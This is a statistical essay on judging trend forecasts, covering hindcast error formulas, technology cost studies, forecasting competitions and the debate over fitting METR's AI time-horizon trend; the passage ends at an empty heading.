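If an analyst estimates μ from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

τ + τ²/m

The first term is the accumulation of future shocks, which would remain even if the analyst knew μ exactly. The second comes from the error in estimating μ. With 16 yearly changes, the typical forecast error is about the size of one yearly shock after one year and about four times that size after ten years. The residual scatter of a log-linear fit does not show this growth. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found that prediction intervals based on residuals were too narrow.

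### The case for full-sample tests

Some econometricians think people trust out-of-sample tests too much. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) examines tests of whether one variable helps predict another, such as whether dividend yields help predict stock returns. Researchers often find a significant relationship in the full sample that disappears out of sample, and conclude that it was spurious.

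Inoue and Kilian offer another explanation, which is that splitting the data discards information. An out-of-sample test therefore has less power, so it more often misses a relationship that exists. They proved that in large samples, full-sample and out-of-sample tests produce false positives equally often, provided the thresholds account for any search among models. In their simulations, the standard one-sided full-sample test always had more power than the out-of-sample tests.

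Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes a related complaint about how researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test, a common way to check whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate. Diebold intended the test for comparing forecasts, but much of the later literature used it on hindcasts to compare models. He argues that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models.

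These arguments are sound for testing whether a relationship exists. For a log-linear trend, that means testing whether the quantity has grown at all, which a high R-squared usually settles. How far a forecast will miss is a separate question. Inoue and Kilian make a similar distinction, noting that the model that forecasts better may even be misspecified. Their proofs also require explanatory variables whose statistical behavior stays the same over time, so they don't cover a trend fitted against the date.

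If structural change means that a relationship holds for only part of the record, a full-sample test will still detect it given enough data, whereas an out-of-sample test may not. Inoue and Kilian count this in favor of the full-sample test. But a forecaster needs to know whether the relationship still holds, so a hindcast that fails after the relationship has ended is informative.

Some critics object that hindcasts offer no protection against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the best. A researcher who dislikes the result of a hindcast can change the model and run it again. Hansen and Timmermann agree that this is possible but show that it takes much more searching than data mining in sample. In their simulations, none of the candidate predictors had any real value. Picking the best of 25 predictors by in-sample fit gave a "significant" result more than 70% of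 the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Out of sample, a researcher had to search through 4,845 models with four predictors each to get a significant result even 5% of the time.

That protection comes from the estimation error that extra coefficients add to a forecast. It is weaker when all the candidate models are equally simple, as when an analyst tries straight lines with different starting dates. Hansen and Timmermann report that choosing the split between fitting and testing data after seeing the results can more than quadruple the false-alarm rate. They recommend publishing both in-sample and out-of-sample results, partly because good forecasts from a model that fits badly are probably luck.

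### Overlap and hindsight

A hindcast study usually contains far less evidence than you would expect from its number of forecasts. In the worked example, a single change in the growth rate caused all of the error in all ten forecasts.

Longer forecasts overlap more. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years, so one unusual year affects both. A 20-year record has room for at most two ten-year forecasts that don't overlap. Ordinary significance tests can fail under these conditions. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports that when tests of the Diebold–Mariano type compare forecasts several steps ahead in small samples, they often produce a negative variance estimate, though a variance cannot be negative.

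To account for overlap, Farmer and Lafond used the random-walk model to generate many artificial copies of their data set. They ran the same hindcasts on each copy and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. The simulated errors overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the comparison is fair if the model is roughly right.

Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who hindcasts the worked example today already knows that growth sped up after year 4 and might choose a short window for that reason. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* describes a hypothetical group that trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and tests it on 2021 to 2025, calling the later years a held-out test set. The model does much worse in actual use. Under the proposed standards, developers would therefore disclose any model selection or tuning that used the test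 data.

Hindsight can also affect which series an analyst studies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at an earlier date couldn't have known which ones to drop. The choice is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it makes the results less informative about a technology whose improvement might stop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results were not sensitive to which data they included.

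Revised data cause a similar problem, because a hindcast often uses better figures than forecasters had at the time. For example, a later revision of the 1870 US census count greatly changed the estimated logistic ceiling. A hindcast from 1870 should use the original figure, even though it is less accurate.

### Pooling many series and registering forecasts

The best remedy for having few independent tests is to hindcast many series. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series were too short to provide much evidence individually, often with only 15 or 20 yearly values. Their volatility also differed greatly. Yearly changes in the logarithm of cost varied about 19 times as much for DRAM memory chips as for US milk, so a simple average of squared errors would mostly have reflected the errors for chips. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility of its own series, estimated only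 from data before the forecast origin.

The series also need careful weighting, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, about a fifth, while an eight-year series supplies three. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively.

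Pooling doesn't make the series independent, since a recession or an oil shock can affect dozens of them in the same year. It also assumes that the technology being forecast behaves like the others. Still, it lets a forecaster account for breaks in trend that haven't yet happened in that technology's own series. In year 4 of the worked example, the quantity's own history contained no errors to learn from, but other technologies might already have had such breaks.

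Registering a forecast before the outcome exists removes hindsight altogether. The forecaster publishes the method, the data and the forecast, and cannot change them later. Forecasting competitions get much of the same benefit by withholding the test data from entrants. However, a ten-year registered forecast takes ten years to score, and early results can mislead. Pearl and Reed's 1920 forecast of the US population was almost exact after ten years but 34% too low after 80.

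## What hindcasts of technology trends and forecasting competitions found

The largest hindcasts of technology trends track costs, because cost per unit is one of the few measures that many technologies share. Farmer and Lafond studied 53 series, in which the average fall in cost ranged from about 1% a year for carbon black to 57% for DNA sequencing. They could make 8,212 forecasts from these data, but based their main results on those up to 20 years ahead.

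Earlier studies usually modeled Moore's law, in the general sense of any cost that falls exponentially with time, as a straight line on a log axis plus independent noise. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, which starts each forecast from the latest cost. They report that it was more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially for forecasts a short time ahead.

### Deriving the forecast error

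The error formula in the previous section, τ + τ²/m, has a short derivation. As before, y is the logarithm of cost (here the natural logarithm), μ its true average yearly change, m the number of past changes used to estimate μ, and τ the number of years ahead. K, the yearly volatility, is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecast is the latest y plus τ times the estimated μ. The outcome is the latest y plus τ times the true μ, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

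error = τ·(true μ − estimated μ) + (sum of τ future shocks)

Each past change has a variance of K², so the average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the first term contributes K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K² each, or K²τ in total. They are independent of the past shocks that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add up:

variance of forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

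For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a typical shock moves the price by about 16%. With m = 5 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 20) = 0.675. Its square root is 0.82, so the typical error is a factor of 2.3. With m = 33, the variance falls to 0.0225 × (10 + 3.03) = 0.293, and the typical error to a factor of 1.7. The table gives typical errors, also as factors, for other distances. Its last column includes a correction explained below.

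| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes | 33 past changes, with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

When the growth rate is estimated from five past changes, uncertainty about it causes two thirds of the variance in forecast error ten years ahead. With 33 changes, it causes less than a quarter, and most of the variance comes from future shocks.

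### Shocks that carry over

The hindcast errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed for autocorrelation, in which part of one year's shock carries over into the next:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here v is a new shock each year and θ is the share of it that recurs the following year. If θ is positive, a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one. The forecast itself stays the same, but its error variance becomes

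σ²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

where σ² is the variance of v, and K² = (1 + θ²)σ². Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula again. Most of the series were too short to provide separate estimates of θ, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. A value of 0.63 matched the hindcast errors best.

Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by the size the model predicts for that technology and for how far ahead the forecast looked. If every technology follows the same kind of process, the results should fall on one Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. The results fit that curve fairly closely. Of 10,000 data sets simulated from the model, between 16% and 21% were further from the curve than the real data, depending on how distance was measured, so the test gave no reason to reject the model.

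This agreement is partly built in, because they chose θ to match the same errors. Still, a single constant had to fit the errors at 20 different distances, and it might have failed. More seriously, the estimates of θ from individual technologies averaged only 0.25, a value the test rejected. Something besides carried-over shocks, such as changing growth rates, may have enlarged the errors. Farmer and Lafond saw clear breaks in some trends but didn't model them, and they couldn't determine whether the model was correctly specified. However, the measured errors include the effects of those breaks, so they are useful to a forecaster even if the model's explanation of them is wrong.

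Forecast errors fell as the history used to make the forecasts grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as expected if growth rates are stable. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years ahead, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year, and continuing that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 dollars. The model's 95% interval for 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

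Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 US cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The model's forecast for that year is 27 cents, about three and a half times the Chinese price, with a 95% interval from 6 cents to $1.24. This comparison exaggerates the error, because the model forecasts the worldwide average price, and a glut had pushed Chinese prices below that average. The outcome is inside the interval, but this is a weak test because the interval's upper bound is 20 times its lower bound.

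Other forecasts of energy costs have erred in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison of expert surveys and extrapolations for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. The same review reports a success for Moore's law, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. Their prediction intervals covered all the data from 2014 to 2018. That test has only one forecast origin and extends a 44-year record by four years.

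### Six laws and 62 technologies

Cost may depend on something other than the date. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws for cost on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. At every forecast origin, they fitted each law by least squares to all the earlier data.

| Law | What the logarithm of cost depends on |
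|---|---|
| Moore | the date |
| Wright | the logarithm of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | the logarithm of cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | the logarithm of the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | both of the quantities in lagged Wright and Goddard |
| Nordhaus | both of the quantities in Moore and Wright |

Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, comes from a 1936 study of airplane costs. It implies that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

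The Nordhaus law is unusually direct evidence that a high R-squared doesn't ensure good forecasts. It includes Moore's and Wright's laws as special cases, so its R-squared is never lower than theirs. It fit the past well, but its forecasts were so poor and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. This is probably because production usually grows exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time. The data then can't separate the effects of time and production, and errors in the two coefficients that cancel within the sample may not cancel beyond it.

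Nagy and colleagues compared the other five laws on 37,745 hindcast errors. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short forecast horizons, while Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law and, to a lesser extent, Moore's did worse at long ones. The evidence that errors grow more slowly under Wright's law than under Moore's was only borderline significant.

For all five laws, the square root of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, grew roughly linearly with how far ahead the forecast looked. It started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year ahead. The midpoints of those ranges imply a typical error of about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of three after 20.

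These are averages, and how hard a trend was to forecast varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Choosing among these laws would therefore have helped a forecaster far less than happening to work on an easy technology. The easiest to forecast included beer, sodium, aluminum and refined cane sugar. The downward trend in the cost of sugar is so weak that Farmer and Lafond left it out of their study.

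### Why experience curves barely beat time trends

An old argument by Sahal explains why Wright's and Moore's laws forecast almost equally well. If cost falls exponentially at rate μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, then cost is also a power law in cumulative production, with exponent μ/r. In the solar module data used by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year and that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. These rates imply an exponent of 0.381, and the direct estimate was 0.380.

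Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, this time treating both as random walks. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but they were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Annual production can fluctuate a lot without changing this result, because cumulative production adds up many years and smooths out the fluctuations. When cumulative production grows as a smooth exponential, it is hard to distinguish from the passage of time. For magnesium, the yearly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 0.63 in natural logs, compared with 0.21 for cumulative production.

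Lafond and colleagues cite one comparison with a different result, a 2008 study by Alberth that found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend. They also warn that their own data come from published experience curves, which probably makes the sample unrepresentative.

Wright's law and Moore's law were almost equally accurate in hindcasts, but they can give different forecasts. If a government doubled a country's rate of solar panel production, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict no change in how fast they fall. Hindcasts can't settle which is right unless they include enough technologies whose production departed from exponential growth, and Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few. It's also uncertain whether production causes costs to fall at all, since lower prices can increase demand and therefore production.

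### Similar R-squared, different errors

In the random-walk model, the R-squared of a log-linear fit depends on the length of the record and the ratio of growth rate to volatility. Two technologies can have the same ratio, yet one can be much harder to forecast than the other.

Farmer and Lafond have 13 years of data for both DNA sequencing and neoprene rubber. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year for sequencing, with a volatility of 0.83. Both figures were about 0.02 for neoprene. The ratio of annual decline to volatility is about one for each, so the model implies an average R-squared of about 0.94 for a log-linear fit to either. By the simpler error formula, a forecast five years ahead would typically miss by a factor of nine for sequencing and by 5% for neoprene.

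Both errors equal about 2.6 years of average progress. R-squared is informative about errors in timing here, as in the earlier comparison of steep and shallow trends, but not about errors in cost, which are usually what a buyer or investor cares about.

The sequencing and neoprene figures fit a general pattern. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile, and a straight line relating volatility to the rate of improvement had an R-squared of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Because volatility rises with the rate of improvement, the ratio of the two, and with it R-squared, tends to stay within a narrower range than the forecast errors.

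Whether extrapolation has any skill depends on the same ratio. The cost of the plastic polyvinyl chloride fell by about 7% a year, with a volatility of 0.06. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the model with θ at 0.63 gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5. A forecast of no change would typically miss by a factor of 2.1, so the trend is clearly worth using. Primary aluminum fell by only 2% a year, with a volatility of 0.08. The same calculation gives a typical error of a factor of 1.8 for the trend forecast and 1.5 for the no-change forecast. Even with all 39 yearly changes in the record, the trend forecast would at best match the no-change forecast.

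The hindcasts therefore show that simple exponential extrapolation has predictive skill for many technologies whose costs have fallen steadily relative to their volatility. R-squared alone could not have shown this. The result applies only to technologies selected for falling costs. Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear electricity, among others, because its cost rose by about 14% a year in their data.

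Trend extrapolation has done less well on other kinds of series. Armstrong cites a 1984 study in which Schnaars used 98 annual series to forecast consumer product sales up to five years ahead. A forecast of no change was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods in the study.

### Fit and accuracy in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions can measure how well in-sample fit predicts forecast accuracy. In 1982, Spyros Makridakis organized the first large one, the M-Competition. It tested 21 extrapolation methods on 1,001 economic series, according to *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*.

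*Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (Makridakis, 1995) summarizes two studies of the correlation between how well a model fitted the past and how well it forecast, one by Makridakis in 1986 and one with Winkler in 1989. The correlation was about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, then dropped to about 0.1 by the fifth and zero by the twelfth. In-sample fit therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy (0.2 squared) even in the first three periods.

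Pant and Starbuck measured the relationship between fit and forecast accuracy again in *Innocents in the Forest* (1990), using the M-Competition's series. Armstrong reports their rank correlations for different error measures.

| Methods compared | Error measure | One period ahead | Six periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seasonal methods | average percentage error | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| 21 methods | root-mean-square error | −0.11 | −0.08 |
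| 13 seasonal methods | root-mean-square error | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 13 seasonal methods, standardized data | root-mean-square error | +0.16 | −0.18 |

The first row deserves the most weight. Root-mean-square error squares the errors, so a few series with large values can dominate it, and Armstrong found that it ranked methods inconsistently from one group of series to another. Even the 0.49 is uncertain because it compares only 13 methods. With 13 items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

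Armstrong concludes that fit is a weak measure of how well a model will forecast, and the earlier studies he cites agree. In 1956, Ferber fitted seven models of total US savings to data from 1923 to 1940 and found only a small relationship between their R-squared and the accuracy of their forecasts for 1947 to 1949. Mayer examined 99 comparisons published in economics journals between 1954 and 1975 and concluded that fit was a poor guide to accuracy. Sexton reached a similar result in 1987 with six models of real estate values in 77 Minnesota counties.

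These correlations may well understate the value of fit. Everyone who enters a competition uses a method that fits reasonably well, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation, as it did in Hahn's example. Adding methods that fit and forecast terribly would raise it. But a forecaster choosing between an exponential and a hyperbola, both with an R-squared above 0.95, is also choosing within a narrow range, so the low correlations are relevant to that choice.

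The competitions differ from technology forecasting in other ways. Their series are economic and business data, many monthly or quarterly, with forecasts up to 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years for annual ones. Fit usually meant the error of one-step-ahead predictions within the sample, not R-squared on a log axis. We therefore can't use the correlations to estimate how well fit predicts the accuracy of a ten-year technology forecast. They do show that the relationship weakens as the forecast horizon lengthens, and technology forecasts often have much longer horizons.

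Choosing a model by the accuracy of its past forecasts seems to work better. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, ran several methods in parallel and chose among them by out-of-sample accuracy at each forecast horizon. On 111 of the M-Competition's series, this beat the competition's best method by a large margin. The competitions also support Meade and Islam's averaging of S-curve forecasts, since combining forecasts repeatedly improved accuracy.

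Some other early lessons have not lasted, including the first competition's apparent finding that simple methods beat sophisticated ones. In that competition, simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent values the most weight, had the lowest average percentage error when applied to seasonally adjusted data. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, report that improved versions of some sophisticated methods have since become competitive, and that neural networks forecast well when they have enormous amounts of data. When they applied several methods to the data from three competitions, the most recent method, an elaborate combination of forecasts, did best on nearly every measure. But they still describe as "faulty" the assumption that the best-fitting model will forecast best.

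### Intervals that are too narrow

In a 1987 study that Makridakis describes, 17% of outcomes fell outside the models' 95% intervals one period ahead and 26% six periods ahead, when only 5% should have. If the errors were normally distributed and centered on the forecast, their true spread was about 1.4 times what the models implied one period ahead and 1.7 times six periods ahead. Makridakis and Winkler found the same problem with every model they used.

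Makridakis blames patterns that change after the data end. Inflation-adjusted copper prices, for example, fell over a couple of years of monthly data, stayed level over 14 years, rose over about 45 years and fell over the whole period since 1800. An interval based on the residuals from any one of these trends assumes that the trend will continue.

Makridakis adds that, contrary to statistical theory, longer records did not reduce forecast errors in the competitions, and concludes that there is little need to search for more data. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, however, fell as they used more history. Their windows were very short to begin with, and technology costs may have steadier growth rates than business series do. A forecaster can check which case applies by running the hindcast with several window lengths, then base the intervals on the hindcast errors at each forecast horizon.

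## The METR time-horizon trend: its fit statistics and its forecasting record

AI models have too short a history for hindcasts on the scale of Farmer and Lafond's, but one trend line is now old enough to check against later results. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published it in March 2025. It tracks models' time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

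### From task results to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For most tasks, the length t is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took when they succeeded. METR's researchers estimated t for the remaining tasks.

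Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The constant β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. (This curve is logistic too, but it relates success to task length and has no bearing on whether growth levels off.)

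The second step is an ordinary log-linear fit of h against release date for 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019, a horizon of two seconds) to o3 (April 2025, 110 minutes). The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, calculated by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

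### The argument from R-squared

In an appendix to the paper, Kwa and colleagues explain that they fitted an exponential "because the fit is very good". The R-squared varied with the data and method but was at least 0.96. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. The researchers thought that with only 12 models, a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict accurately.

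They also conceded that a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises, can fit anything an exponential can. The early part of a logistic curve also looks very similar to an exponential, so without signs of slowing, they wrote, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

With so few data points, it is sensible to prefer a model with few parameters, but the R-squared adds little support for that choice. The fitted line rises about 3.3 orders of magnitude, and over that range an R-squared of 0.96 still allows scatter around the line by a factor of about 1.6, equivalent to four to five months of growth. GPT-2 and GPT-3, both released before 2021, account for two thirds of the variance in release dates, so the slope depends heavily on them.

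A log-linear fit can also have a high R-squared when the growth rate has changed substantially. Suppose the horizon had doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.6 months after that, with no noise. A log-linear fit to that series, sampled at the release dates of METR's 12 models, has an R-squared of 0.98 and a doubling time of 6 months.

The paper has better evidence for an exponential trend than its R-squared. Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more. That record was too short to give a precise slope, so they wrote 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds and measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well. The recent trend, extended backward, agreed with the older models' results within the margin of error. This was an out-of-sample test, but it used older models, so it couldn't show whether growth was about to speed up.

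The data already contained one sign of a speed-up. The last model, o3, was further above the long-run line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues reported this and gave several faster rates alongside the headline rate.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth over 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | all | 207 days | 8-fold |
| 2023–2025 | without the shortest | 172 days | 12-fold |
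| 2024 | all | 143 days | 19-fold |
| 2024 | without the shortest | about three months | 100-fold |

The last two rows both cover 2024 models, but leaving out the shortest tasks changes the forecast by a factor of five. Kwa and colleagues rightly cautioned that they had too few models to tell whether the faster growth was noise, and that an extrapolation from 2024 alone "would not be robust". The R-squared of the fit to the long record didn't help choose among these growth rates, and the forecast depended mostly on that choice.

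### Faster rates and a lower R-squared

Estimates of the doubling time kept falling as new models appeared. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024.

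The news site Aigazine reported an R-squared of 0.93 for the faster trend between 2023 and 2026 and took it as a sign that the acceleration wasn't noise. But R-squared compares the fitted trend with a flat line, and testing for acceleration means comparing the new slope with the old one.

The recent trend has a lower R-squared than the long one, at 0.93, mainly because the shorter record spans a smaller range, not because the trend is less regular. The horizon rose about 2.3 orders of magnitude, from four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for the best model of February 2026. By the range formula, the scatter around the recent trend is a factor of about 1.5, slightly less than an R-squared of 0.96 allows over the longer record.

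Evidence from outside METR's tasks also supports the speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. It seems to have started with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

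### A sigmoid whose inflection point had passed

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data don't support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, a logistic curve with three constants, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

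The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. On the original scale, the sigmoid's R-squared works out at about 0.99 and the exponential's at about 0.87.

This comparison favors the sigmoid because it scores both curves by squared error in minutes, which is what Ge and colleagues minimized when they fitted the sigmoid. METR fitted the exponential by minimizing squared error in logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, the early models have little effect on the score. Predicting five minutes for GPT-2, which is 150 times too long, would add less than 2 to the mean squared error, while a 15% error for GPT-5, with its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, adds 28.

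Another of their results suggests how much the fitting method matters. They tried a curve that multiplies two exponentials, one for an AI model's base abilities and one for its reasoning. METR's simple exponential is a special case of this curve, so the curve could not have fit worse if both had been fitted the same way. Its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times the simple exponential's, because they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

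Ge and colleagues say that the sigmoid and METR's curve are "not directly comparable since they optimize different loss functions", and that the sigmoid fit is in-sample. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they describe continued exponential growth as plausible.

Their case for a plateau also rests on an explanation of the growth. They argue that scaling up base models had become prohibitively expensive, and that reasoning then supplied a second burst of growth that would fade too unless another breakthrough followed. Epoch AI's finding fits the first half of this account. The second half depends on how often breakthroughs arrive, which can't be determined from 15 horizons.

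The sigmoid implies a limit of twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. METR's current paper gives a slightly longer horizon for o3. Interpolating the listed values to the inflection point on 6 June gives about 1 hour 43 minutes, so the limit is about 3.4 hours.

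At least one model had passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which Cotra (2026) gives as about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was above the ceiling.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this forecast as its leading example of people who expect growth to level off just as they are analyzing it. The logistic fits to the simulated contagion described earlier had the same problem. Ge and colleagues nevertheless repeated their argument at a 2026 machine-learning conference in *Position*, whose full title drops the question mark and states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

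METR's case against fitting a logistic curve is only partly right. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current measurements, calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential. METR's objection that small differences in the early data can give "wildly different asymptotes" is sounder.

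### A hyperbola with the same flaw

A few months earlier, the same kind of comparison had led to the opposite conclusion. After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* argued that the horizon would become infinite at a date in the near future. The sum of squared errors was 0.21 for one of its hyperbolas and 1.29 for an exponential.

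The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. When another user fitted the exponential directly to the horizons, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The post now opens with an acknowledgment of the mistake.

A log-fitted exponential therefore scored worse than both a curve that was about to rise steeply and one that was about to level off. Almost any flexible curve fitted on the original scale would score better than the exponential on that scale.

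Correcting the scale doesn't show which curve is right. The user who found the error also tried a double exponential, which almost matched the plain exponential over the data but grew much faster afterward. A sigmoid looked just as good and grew much more slowly. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* modeled the ability of AI systems with a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law and an S-curve, and found that the forecasts depended heavily on which one was used and that the data gave little basis for choosing.

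### The vertical axis is an estimate

Transistor counts are simple tallies, but a time horizon comes out of a statistical model, and a different model gives different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to follow a flexible rising curve f, the same for every AI model:

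log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success and α is the model's ability. If f is a straight line, the equation is METR's curve with the same slope for every model.

The estimated f was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

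Frontier models crossed most of the flat stretch in the 19 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 29 minutes in METR's paper. A steady climb in log human time over that period would look like a near-pause on an axis of difficulty, with faster progress before and after. Horizons in this range are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rates changes the estimate a lot.

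Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted held-out task results better than METR's method did. This is a reason to prefer their horizon estimates, but it isn't evidence about forecasts, because the held-out results didn't come from later AI models. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. But the line is straight only in log human time. On a difficulty axis, the same progress would have a different shape and R-squared.

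Other choices mostly move the horizons without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human times as uncertain rather than exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

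The difference arises because doubling every human time doubles every horizon, which raises the line on a log axis without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The horizon estimates became less reliable as models began to solve nearly all of the tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the mistake had also slightly steepened the trend. By May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

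### Scoring the forecasts

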